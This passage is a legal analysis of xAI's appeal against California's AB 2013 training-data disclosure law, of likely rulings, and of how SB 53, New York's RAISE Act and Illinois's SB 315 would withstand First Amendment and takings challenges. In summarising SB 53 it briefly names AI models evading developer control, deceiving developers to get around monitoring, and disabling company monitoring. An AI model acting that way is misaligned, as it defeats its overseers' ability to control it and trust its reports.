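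xAI's main complaint is about the level of detail. It asks whether a "dataset" means every collection a developer might retrieve from a website such as Creative Commons, or a broad category such as public information on the internet. Under the topic on purpose, it can't tell whether it must reveal how it values individual datasets or may simply say that the data make its models more effective. Together with the statute's switch between "train" and "development", xAI says, this uncertainty could lead cautious developers to publish more than the law requires. California's position, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), is that the statute gives sufficient guidance.

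Bernal held that the record was too thin to show that xAI would probably win. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that under Ninth Circuit precedent a list of requirements isn't vague merely because it isn't exhaustive. It did seem unclear to him whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from a third party or builds into its own, but xAI had not alleged that it operates any such systems.

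His point about "dataset" is only a partial answer. A developer may know what a dataset is and still not know whether a high-level summary must mention every one. But "high-level" suggests that broad categories are enough, and a statute can be unclear in some cases without being unconstitutional.

The vagueness claim is also in tension with the takings claim. To win on trade secrets, xAI has to show that AB 2013 requires it to reveal them, but in its vagueness claim it argues that nobody can tell what the law requires. xAI can plead the two as alternatives, but every argument that a general summary satisfies the law weakens both.

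### What official guidance could fix

California's attorney general could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a sample summary or stating that broad categories of sources are enough. Federal courts consider an enforcement agency's narrowing interpretation when they decide whether a state law is vague. They give less weight to a lawyer's assurance in court. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to uphold a speech restriction just because the government promised to use it responsibly.

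If California's guidance accepted general categories, it would weaken both claims, but if it demanded a list of named websites and suppliers, it would answer the vagueness claim and make the takings claim much stronger. Sokhansanj adds that if the attorney general treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as adequate, even implicitly, xAI would probably have to show why a similar summary would harm it more than it harmed them.

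Guidance might not protect developers completely. Local prosecutors and some private plaintiffs can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they may read AB 2013 differently. Amending the statute would be safer.

### Designs that lower the risk

Redaction is the most direct protection against a takings claim. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, lets them remove trade secrets from those documents. It also keeps trade secrets out of the government's public reports. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve but warns that they may undercut transparency. Manufacturers in Oregon had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, which supports the warning. If AB 2013 had a redaction clause with no check on its use, developers could disclose almost nothing about their data sources. A legislature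 could limit this by requiring them to describe what they withheld and why, and by letting an official review the claim.

A state could instead have developers report only to a regulator. As long as officials kept the reports confidential, even when someone filed a public-records request, rivals wouldn't see them and the information would remain a trade secret. But customers wouldn't see the reports either, and Bernal accepted AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech because it informs customers. The state would therefore need a different justification, such as helping officials enforce privacy law.

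Limiting a law to future models would avoid unfairly changing the rules after a developer has invested. But it would deprive the public of information about models already in use, although that loss would shrink as newer models replaced them. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat old datasets used in new models. Under *Horne*, advance notice may not defeat every takings claim, so the law would be safer if it also allowed redaction.

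Hattingh thinks that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on the most capable models, are more secure than AB 2013, partly because they exempt trade secrets. He also argues that their purpose, preventing deaths and billion-dollar damage, is a more urgent public interest than helping people compare products. Neither the exemptions nor the purpose would cure vague wording. To do that, a legislature has to define its terms or prescribe a form that shows developers how much detail to give.

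## Reading the decision: what each possible outcome would change

No report of a ruling in xAI's appeal had appeared by 5 December 2026, 17 days after the hearing, so AB 2013 still applies to every developer it covers. The judges' reasons will matter more than which side wins. California could win on grounds that protect disclosure laws across the West, or on grounds that affect only xAI. xAI could win an order that leaves every other developer bound by the law.

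### The realistic outcomes

| Outcome | AB 2013 | xAI | Other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California wins under *Zauderer* | Stays in force | Keeps publishing; its speech claim is close to lost | Factual disclosures become much easier to defend |
| California wins under intermediate scrutiny | Stays in force | Keeps publishing; can look for evidence that the summaries don't help customers | Defensible if the state can show a real benefit |
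| California wins because xAI's record is thin | Stays in force | Keeps publishing; can return with specific evidence | Little change |
| The case goes back for a topic-by-topic analysis | Stays in force meanwhile | Keeps publishing; gets another chance at an injunction | Depends on the instructions to the trial judge |
| Partial injunction | Blocked for some topics or models, at least for xAI | Publishes a shorter summary | Lawmakers learn which items to avoid |
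| xAI wins on speech | Blocked for xAI and open to attack by others | Can stop publishing for now | Most exposed |
| xAI wins on takings | Blocked where it would expose xAI's secrets | Withholds those secrets or seeks payment | Limited effect, especially on laws that protect trade secrets |
| xAI wins on vagueness | Blocked for xAI until California clarifies it | Can stop publishing for now | Limited effect on laws with clear terms |

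A win for California under intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely result. The trial judge applied that test, as did the Ninth Circuit in *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-pricing case, and in *Sanchez* for the emissions reports it allowed. The panel could follow those rulings without settling any new legal question. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low", but he thought the case was still worth fighting because the consequences of losing could be large.

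California's narrowest win would be a ruling only that xAI offered too little evidence under any plausible test. But the same thin record could lead to a win for xAI if the panel thinks California had to supply the missing evidence. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues that the trial judge accepted that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient state interest, then ruled against the company by speculating about what California might someday prove.

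If the panel sends the case back for more analysis, it might vacate (cancel) the trial judge's order. That would not block AB 2013, because the order only denied xAI an injunction, and canceling it would not put one in place. xAI would still need the panel to direct that an injunction be granted, or a new ruling from Judge Bernal granting one.

A partial injunction could block AB 2013's questions about purpose and leave the factual ones in force. The obvious model is *Sanchez*, the split ruling on climate reports. The court could also protect only the models that xAI released before the law existed, which would fit the takings claim better than the speech claim.

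Before striking part of a California statute, a court has to consider whether that part is separable from the rest in grammar and function, and whether the legislature would have enacted the rest without it. AB 2013 lists its topics separately, so the grammatical question is easy. It would be harder to decide whether lawmakers would have wanted a summary that omitted, say, the sources of the data.

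xAI could win on speech in two quite different ways. The panel might hold that the summaries aren't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny, or accept xAI's view that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising and that no other lenient test applies. LawAI warns that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* could constrain disclosure rules well beyond AI, including common financial ones. Alternatively, the panel might apply intermediate scrutiny and find that California hasn't yet justified this particular law. Other states could respond to that ruling by collecting better evidence, and California might still win at trial.

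### Four things to check in the opinion

1. **Did the court publish it?** The first page of a Ninth Circuit decision is marked "for publication" or "not for publication". Only a published opinion sets a binding precedent.
2. **Which test did at least two of the three judges adopt?** A judge who agrees with the result may give different reasons in a separate opinion. The name of the test can also mislead. The Knight Institute proposes a "relaxed standard" of its own, so a reader should look at what the state had to prove and whether it needed evidence.
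3. **Did they rule on the whole law or only on xAI's case?** A finding that AB 2013 is valid as applied to xAI leaves room for a developer in a different position, and so does a finding that it is invalid as applied to xAI.
4. **Whom does the order protect?** The answer is usually in the final instructions to the trial court, where the judges say whether they affirm, reverse or vacate the order and whether they direct the trial judge to issue an injunction.

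Staff summaries at the front of published opinions are useful for finding these points, but they have no legal force. The summary in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media case, includes a note that it is not part of the opinion.

### Where the ruling would bind, and where it would not

The Ninth Circuit covers Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington, as well as Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. A published opinion would bind federal trial judges in all of them, so it would affect a challenge to a disclosure law in Washington as much as one in California.

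A published opinion might bind later courts in the circuit on more than the result required. In *Barapind v. Enomoto* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that a published ruling on a relevant issue becomes circuit law if the judges resolved the issue after reasoned consideration, even if they didn't need to resolve it to decide the case. If the panel gives reasons why AB 2013 passes both *Zauderer* and intermediate scrutiny, both conclusions could bind. If it assumes that one test applies, the choice of test stays open.

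An unpublished memorandum would govern xAI's own case, and lawyers elsewhere could cite it, but no later panel would have to follow it. The court is more likely to publish because the case raises new questions and drew much outside interest. An unpublished decision would suggest a narrow ruling, probably about the record.

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the opinion, but they can if they find it convincing. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, points out that a ruling against AB 2013 wouldn't automatically invalidate other states' laws but would give AI companies a template for challenging them. A developer that wants to block a New York law would normally sue New York officials in New York, where Second Circuit precedent applies.

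A judge in New York could find support in those precedents for either side's reading of a Ninth Circuit opinion. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont rule that required labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone couldn't justify it. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, filed at the Supreme Court in the Oregon case, uses *Amestoy* to argue that the dairy producers would have lost in the Ninth Circuit. But in 2001 the Second Circuit upheld Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury, applying *Zauderer* even though nobody had deceived customers.

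The Ninth Circuit's decision won't bind state courts either, including California's. They must follow the US Supreme Court on questions about the US Constitution, but they treat lower federal courts' rulings only as persuasive. This could matter for AB 2013 because lawsuits under California's Unfair Competition Law often take place in state court.

### Moody and challenges to a whole law

*Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on the Florida and Texas social media laws, made it harder to win a free-speech challenge to a law on its face, rather than as applied to one company.

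The lower courts in those cases had focused on how the laws affected feeds such as Facebook's. But the laws might also have reached direct messages, online marketplaces and other services, where the free-speech issues could be quite different. The Supreme Court sent both cases back and told the lower courts to determine everything the laws covered, decide which applications violated the First Amendment, and compare those with the rest. A law is invalid on its face under the First Amendment only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its constitutional ones.

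California has used this rule in other cases. In a Ninth Circuit appeal over the state's children's online privacy law, its Attorney General argued that the trial judge had blocked the entire act without applying the proper framework for facial challenges (*AG Opening Brief*, 2026).

xAI mostly avoids the problem, because only its vagueness claim attacks the law on its face. On speech and takings, it doesn't have to show what AB 2013 means for a university that releases a free model or a small firm that retrains someone else's. In return, a win on either claim would not by itself make the law invalid for those developers.

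The panel could still write an opinion that applies to nearly every developer. In *X Corp.*, decided after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a facial challenge because the reports on contested content raised the same First Amendment issues for every social media company. If this panel said that training-data summaries are never commercial speech, most developers could rely on that reasoning. A takings ruling would apply less broadly, because one company's evidence that its data sources are secret and valuable shows very little about another company's sources.

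### CASA and the reach of an injunction

Even if a court thinks a law is invalid for everyone, it can't necessarily order the state to stop enforcing it against everyone. Several federal judges had blocked nationwide President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, including for people who weren't part of the lawsuits. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A court may give the plaintiffs before it complete relief but nothing beyond that.

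Complete relief for one plaintiff sometimes unavoidably helps other people. If a court orders a man to turn down loud music because one neighbour sued, the whole street gets quieter. But California's attorney general could enforce AB 2013 against OpenAI and Google while leaving xAI alone, and xAI would be no worse off. It might even benefit, since it could read its rivals' summaries without publishing its own.

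*CASA* was about a federal policy, but the Court's reasoning concerned the powers of federal judges, so it should also apply to injunctions against state laws. The Court had already narrowed one such injunction in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), letting Idaho enforce restrictions on medical treatment for transgender minors against everyone except the plaintiffs while the case continued.

Other developers therefore can't infer much about whether an injunction would protect them from xAI's description of the case, in its injunction motion, as an "action seeking statewide relief." After *CASA*, the most natural order would bar the attorney general from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI. Another developer could bring its own suit or try to form a class action, which *CASA* left available. A trade association could also sue for its members, but that route has become less reliable. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice,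 LLC v. Bonta* (2025) notes that a Ninth Circuit ruling in September 2025 showed how hard it can be for an association to establish standing on behalf of technology companies.

In practice, a broad published opinion could protect other developers better than the injunction would. A trial judge in California would have to apply its reasoning to the next developer that sued, and the attorney general might choose not to spend money on cases he expected to lose. California agreed not to enforce the contested reporting rules after *X Corp.*, which shows that a preliminary ruling can end a dispute.

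An injunction would leave gaps in protection even for xAI. It would bind the attorney general and people acting in concert with him, but it wouldn't obviously stop a private plaintiff from suing under the Unfair Competition Law, although that plaintiff would face the same constitutional objections.

### Why the reason for a California win matters

If California wins under *Zauderer*, a later challenger has to argue that the required disclosure is controversial, not really factual, or too burdensome. A judge can often assess those points by reading the law. If California wins under intermediate scrutiny, a challenger can also question the law's benefits, and the state then has to show that they are real.

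Suppose a state requires developers to publish how much electricity each model uses per answer. Under *Zauderer*, the state could argue that the number describes the product and that reporting it doesn't interfere with anything else the developer wants to say. Under intermediate scrutiny, the developer could ask for evidence that customers would understand the number or change their behaviour because of it. A state may have no such evidence for a new disclosure rule, because nobody has yet published the information. An earlier win for AB 2013 wouldn't supply it, since the evidence in that case would concern training data.

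That makes it easier to file a plausible challenge, even if the state eventually wins. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Delay is a particular problem in this field because a summary published two years late may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

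How much easier it becomes to defend a disclosure law depends on how strictly courts apply intermediate scrutiny. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on common sense when it decided that disclosure would reduce "information asymmetries", where sellers know things buyers don't. xAI told the Supreme Court that the result was "no test at all", since every disclosure law gives information to people who lacked it. If xAI is right, intermediate scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit is already close to *Zauderer*, and California's supporters have less reason to fear it. But the court examined the evidence more closely in *Sanchez*, and if a panel upheld AB 2013 using that approach, the next state would have more to prove.

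A win under *Zauderer* would protect only requirements to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. In *Stolfi*, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law that also made companies explain their price increases. A state that wants developers to explain a decision, rather than report a fact, might therefore prefer a precedent under intermediate scrutiny.

### Rehearing and the date a ruling takes effect

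The losing side can ask the same three judges to reconsider, or ask the full court to send the case to a larger panel. A majority of the eligible active judges must vote for the larger panel, and they rarely do. The proceedings after *Stolfi* show how long this process can take.

| Step | Usual limit in a case like xAI's | What happened in *Stolfi* |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | None | 26 August 2025 |
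| Petition for rehearing | 14 days, unless the court extends it | 30 September 2025 |
| Court denies rehearing | None | 23 October 2025 |
| Mandate | 7 days after the denial | 31 October 2025 |
| Petition to the Supreme Court | 90 days after the denial, with up to 60 more | 20 February 2026 |

The mandate is the formal step that returns a case to the trial court. Even if the panel orders an injunction for xAI, the trial judge would normally issue it only after the mandate arrives. California could ask for a delay while it seeks further review. AB 2013 would therefore normally still apply to developers, including xAI, on the day of a ruling against California, unless the panel makes its order effective immediately.

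The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Zermeno-Gomez* (2017) that trial judges in the circuit must follow a published opinion from the day it appears, even if the mandate hasn't issued. If xAI wins in a published opinion, another developer might be able to use it in a new lawsuit during the few weeks when xAI is still waiting for its own injunction.

### *PhRMA v. O'Day* at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may change the rules before xAI's case reaches it. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) lists two questions in PhRMA's petition for review of *Stolfi*. One is whether a reporting requirement gets and passes intermediate scrutiny if it aims to correct "product-specific" information asymmetries. The other is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret.

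Oregon first waived its right to respond. According to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), xAI filed its amicus brief on 26 March, and four days later the Court asked Oregon for a response. The state opposed review in the Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reported that on 22 June the Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it. As of 5 December, no report had appeared of the Solicitor General's answer or of a decision on whether to hear the case.

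The request is a sign of interest. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026) says that the Court makes only about a dozen such requests each term and eventually hears roughly 70–75% of those cases. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which hopes that the Court will reverse *Stolfi*, and his percentage looks high. *An Empirical Analysis of Supreme Court Certiorari Petition Procedures* (Thompson and Wachtell, 2009) found that the Court took about a third of such cases. Even that is far above the rate for ordinary petitions, which is about one in a hundred.

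xAI's brief in the case serves its own lawsuit too. xAI tells the justices that Judge Bernal "felt bound" by *Stolfi* when he classified the training-data summaries as commercial speech. PhRMA makes the same connection. Oregon had described *Stolfi* as a ruling about the price of a physical product in a long-established, highly regulated industry. PhRMA replies that AI fits none of that description, yet a court has already applied *Stolfi* to it.

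xAI also argues that the Ninth Circuit values silence less than speech. If Oregon had *banned* drug companies from explaining their prices, it says, the court would surely have applied strict scrutiny, so it should do the same when Oregon requires an explanation. The comparison has some force for a company that must write a narrative about its own strategy. It is weaker for plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court treated a ban and a required disclosure as materially different, because a disclosure gives the public more information rather than less.

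On takings, xAI says that California used *Stolfi* in the trial court to argue that xAI should have expected closer regulation even though generative AI is new. A ruling for PhRMA on trade secrets would weaken California's argument, but xAI would still have to identify a secret that AB 2013 would expose.

If the justices take the case and reverse, the consequences for AB 2013 will depend on how they do it:

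- They could limit commercial speech to offers of a transaction. That would be the worst result for California, because it would undermine a win under *Zauderer* as well as one under intermediate scrutiny. Both tests depend on the speech being commercial.
- They could keep intermediate scrutiny but require better evidence than common sense. California would then have to show that customers use the summaries or would benefit from them.
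- They could object mainly to compelled explanations. Oregon's rules require a narrative of all major factors behind a price increase, and Morgan stresses how hard it is to know when such a narrative is complete. AB 2013's questions about purpose would be at risk, but most of its topics ask for facts.

PhRMA's own argument offers California some protection. PhRMA says companies must still disclose their governance to investors because those facts describe what is being sold, a share in the company. It objects to Oregon's law partly because a pricing strategy describes neither the drug nor the terms of sale. California could argue that training data does describe the product, so a ruling that followed PhRMA's distinction might strike down Oregon's law without deciding whether AB 2013 is valid.

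The Solicitor General has no fixed deadline but often files such briefs by early December. If the Court agreed by mid-January 2027 to hear the case, it could rule by about the end of June. A later grant would probably push the argument into the term that begins in October 2027. The Ninth Circuit could wait for the Supreme Court's ruling before deciding xAI's appeal, though nothing requires it to. If the Ninth Circuit rules first and the losing side petitions the Supreme Court, the justices could hold the petition until they decide *O'Day*, then tell the Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

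If the justices refuse to hear *O'Day*, *Stolfi* stays binding in the nine western states. A refusal wouldn't mean they agree with *Stolfi*, and xAI could raise the same questions in its own petition.

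## Testing other state AI transparency laws

The appeal concerns only AB 2013, but the same free-speech rules apply to other state AI laws. Transformer names three that a broad ruling for xAI could damage: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These frontier-model laws require developers of the most capable models to publish or report safety information. They protect trade secrets much better than AB 2013 does, but they also require developers to explain and predict more, and the Ninth Circuit has been suspicious of such requirements.

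Each law combines several duties. Some resemble the emissions-reporting requirement that the court allowed in *Sanchez*, while others resemble the climate-risk reporting requirement it blocked. Assessing the legal exposure of each clause is therefore more useful than assessing that of the whole law.

### Five questions to ask about a clause

1. Does it call for facts or judgements? A model's release date is a fact. A view about whether the model could help someone build a weapon is a judgement, even if the developer has good evidence for it. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges in the climate case spent much of the January hearing testing where this line falls.
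2. Who receives the information? A confidential report to a regulator keeps secrets away from rivals, but it can still raise a free-speech problem. The children's privacy reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta* went only to the attorney general, on request, and the statute kept them from the public.
3. Is it about a product on sale? The closer the information is to something customers buy, the more likely a court is to treat it as commercial speech and apply a lenient test.
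4. Can the developer protect its trade secrets? A right to redact them weakens a takings claim. It does little for a speech claim, because the developer still has to write the rest.
5. How heavy is the burden? *Zauderer* is mainly about interference with other things the company wants to say. Under stricter tests, a court also asks whether the state could get what it needs with a smaller demand.

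The first and third questions matter most because they largely determine which test applies. A clause that calls for judgements and has little to do with a sale will probably face strict scrutiny. AB 2013 does fairly well on both questions but is weakest on the fourth.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

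Few companies meet these conditions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, although analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This limited coverage would help California if the state had to show that its law was narrowly tailored.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a precise definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

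- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The duties differ a good deal on the first three questions:

| SB 53 duty | Facts or judgements? | Who sees it? | About a product on sale? | Closest climate report |
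|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mostly judgements | The public | Partly | SB 261 risk report |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Judgements | The public | Partly | SB 261 risk report |
| Basic facts about a new model | Facts | The public | Usually | Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Both | The public | Usually | Between the two |
| Incident reports | Mostly facts | State officials | Sometimes | Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
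| Summaries of risk from internal use | Mostly judgements | State officials | No | SB 261 risk report, but confidential |

A developer may redact any of the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. A takings claim like xAI's would be hard to win against a law that allows these redactions.

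### The published safety framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, follow it and publish it on its website. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten matters the framework must address, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

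This is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to legal challenge. It resembles the climate-risk report under SB 261. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) explains that companies also had to outline in that report how they intended to address the risks. Both documents require a company to describe publicly events that may never happen and explain how it would deal with them.

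*X Corp.* creates a second problem for SB 53. The law makes developers reveal at what point they consider a model dangerous, much as the social media law made companies reveal how they defined hate speech. One of the listed dangers is a model that evades human control, and people in the industry disagree sharply about how likely that is. A developer that considered it science fiction would still have to explain how it assesses and manages the risk. xAI could argue that this is the kind of "speculative and contested policy question" that defeated SB 261.

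California could reply that a framework is mostly about engineering. Much of it describes what the developer already does, and a developer can explain who has access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without taking a position on anything controversial. SB 53 is also about harm that a developer's product might do to other people, whereas SB 261 was about harm to the reporting company.

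California could also point out that developers choose their own thresholds. This argument is weaker because the social media law also let companies choose their own definitions, and the Ninth Circuit still blocked it.

A better argument is that SB 53 regulates conduct as well as speech. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and publication lets others check whether it does. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that in effect made law schools help military recruiters, including by sending out notices for them. The Court reasoned that the compelled speech was incidental to a rule about conduct. But those notices were short and factual, while SB 53 requires explanations on ten topics, which are harder to call incidental.

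It isn't clear that a framework is commercial speech either. Customers may use it to choose a product, but it is meant to protect anyone a disaster might harm, including people who have never used the model. In its findings, the legislature mentions consumers but says much more about public safety and informing the government. California could compare the framework to a pesticide's safety warning, which is information about a product even though it also protects bystanders. If the court accepted that comparison, it could apply intermediate scrutiny.

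If not, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and it has a better chance with SB 53 than with AB 2013. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because a challenger could ask why developers can't send their frameworks to the state in confidence. SB 53 already uses that method for risks from internal use, which suggests that California considers it workable. The state would need to explain what publication adds, such as allowing outside researchers to find flaws that officials would miss.

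The court might also suggest voluntary publication, as it did for Scope 3 emissions. The legislature anticipated this, finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that some did not provide consistent or sufficient information. A court would probably want evidence for that finding.

SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California could compare this to the explanations of price increases in *Stolfi*. But a price increase is part of a sale, while a company may change its safety rules for reasons that have little to do with customers. This requirement is therefore about as vulnerable to challenge as the requirement to publish the framework.

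If California lost on the publication requirement, it could still try to keep the duty to write and follow a framework. It would also keep its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith. xAI's appeal is about a right to stay silent, so a win wouldn't directly affect that ban. Developers that kept publishing frameworks voluntarily would still have to describe them honestly.

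### The report that accompanies a new model

Before or when it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, a developer must publish a transparency report. For every frontier developer, the report covers seven items:

1. its website;
2. a way for people to contact it;
3. the release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images;
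6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions on its use.

These items are at least as safe from legal challenge as AB 2013's. They are facts about a product, most developers announce them anyway, and none would help a rival much. Describing "intended uses" requires slightly more judgment than the others, but a developer only has to state the purpose it has chosen for the model.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. Whether evaluators were involved, and how far, is a fact, but the results can be facts or judgements, depending on how a developer presents them. For example, a developer that reports that a model answered 60% of the questions on a virology test is stating a measurement, but it gives an opinion if it adds that the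 model is unlikely to help anyone make a virus.

The law doesn't tell developers what to conclude, and they are summarising work they have already done. However, they did that work under a framework the state required, so a challenger could argue that California made them form the opinion as well as publish it. A court could let California require test results but block any duty to interpret them. That would follow *Sanchez* closely, but few people could understand the published numbers.

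California has the stronger argument on burden because developers can put all this information in a model card or a similar document called a system card. Objecting would be awkward for xAI because it recommended model cards as an alternative to AB 2013's summaries, although it could say it meant voluntary model cards.

### Incident reports

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

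- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

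This is one of the parts of the law safest from legal challenge. A developer reports an event involving its own model, as a factory might report a chemical leak, and nobody outside government reads the report unless officials pass it on. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report that the Office must produce from 1 January 2027. Because the state writes that report, it doesn't compel any developer to speak.

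The fourth category is the least certain. A developer has to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe, and researchers often disagree about this. But the developer is interpreting a specific event rather than predicting the future. Because officials can't respond to an emergency they don't know about, California would also have a strong argument under any test.

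The commercial speech defence may not cover every incident report, because some incidents will involve models that a developer hasn't released, and reports about those models give customers no information. But if every mandatory accident report had to pass strict scrutiny for that reason, rules for aviation, medicine and workplace safety would be in doubt too. Judges would have good reason to look for a way to avoid that result.

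### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use their most capable models inside the company before releasing them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

This clause seems weak on the two most important questions, because the summaries consist largely of judgements and concern models that may never go on sale. California could hardly call them commercial speech on the theory it uses to defend AB 2013.

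*NetChoice v. Bonta* shows that confidentiality may not be enough. But the court in that case was particularly worried that the law would push companies to restrict what children could read online. A summary of risks from internal use, such as whether a model could disable the company's monitoring, does not restrict what an outside audience can read.

Confidentiality does help California show that its method is limited. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The alternatives a challenger could suggest against the published framework are also less useful here, because outsiders can't test a model they can't use and the state can't estimate the risks by itself. So this clause may be likely to attract strict scrutiny but have a reasonable chance of surviving it.

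The trade-secret protection differs from the redaction rule, which applies to documents a developer publishes and so doesn't expressly cover what the developer sends in confidence. But the developer writes the summary and can leave out technical detail. If the state later broke its promise of confidentiality, the developer could also rely on *Monsanto*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect, so descriptions from 2025 are unreliable. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

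The new version copies much of SB 53, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* suggests. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, ten framework topics and right to redact. But the text the New York State Senate published differs from SB 53 in several ways that affect its exposure to a legal challenge.

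The most important difference is in the framework clause. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a general answer that satisfied California might fall short in New York. The demand for detail strengthens a challenger's argument that the law is burdensome. It also makes conflicts with trade secrets more likely, although a developer can still redact them, and makes the framework look less like a product label and more like the climate-risk reports.

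New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline makes reporting more burdensome, but the reports still state facts rather than opinions. The 72 hours can start when a developer knows enough to form a *reasonable belief* that an incident has occurred, so some early reports will be provisional, and the developer may correct them later.

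New York's confidentiality rule for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts assessments submitted under section 1421 from public-records requests, but section 1422 is the one that requires developers to submit them. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the law also tells officials to accept the summaries confidentially. Until someone corrects the reference, developers can argue slightly more strongly that the state hasn't properly protected their secrets.

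Unlike SB 53, New York's law also requires large developers to file a statement with the state every two years, giving their business names, addresses, contacts and major owners. A privately held company must name anyone who has held a stake of 5% or more in the past five years. The consumer argument doesn't fit this requirement because the information isn't about a product. But companies routinely file such facts with governments, so a free-speech challenge seems unlikely to succeed.

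### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records a vote of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Senate adopted four amendments and the House none, so the Senate's version became law.

Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an independent audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini. In 2027, large developers releasing a model will therefore have to summarise the risk assessments they made under their framework, even though Illinois won't yet require them to have one. In practice, they will already have a framework because of California's law.

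Most of the disclosure clauses match those in California's SB 53, including the word "approaches" and the right to redact. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York. The main addition is the audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

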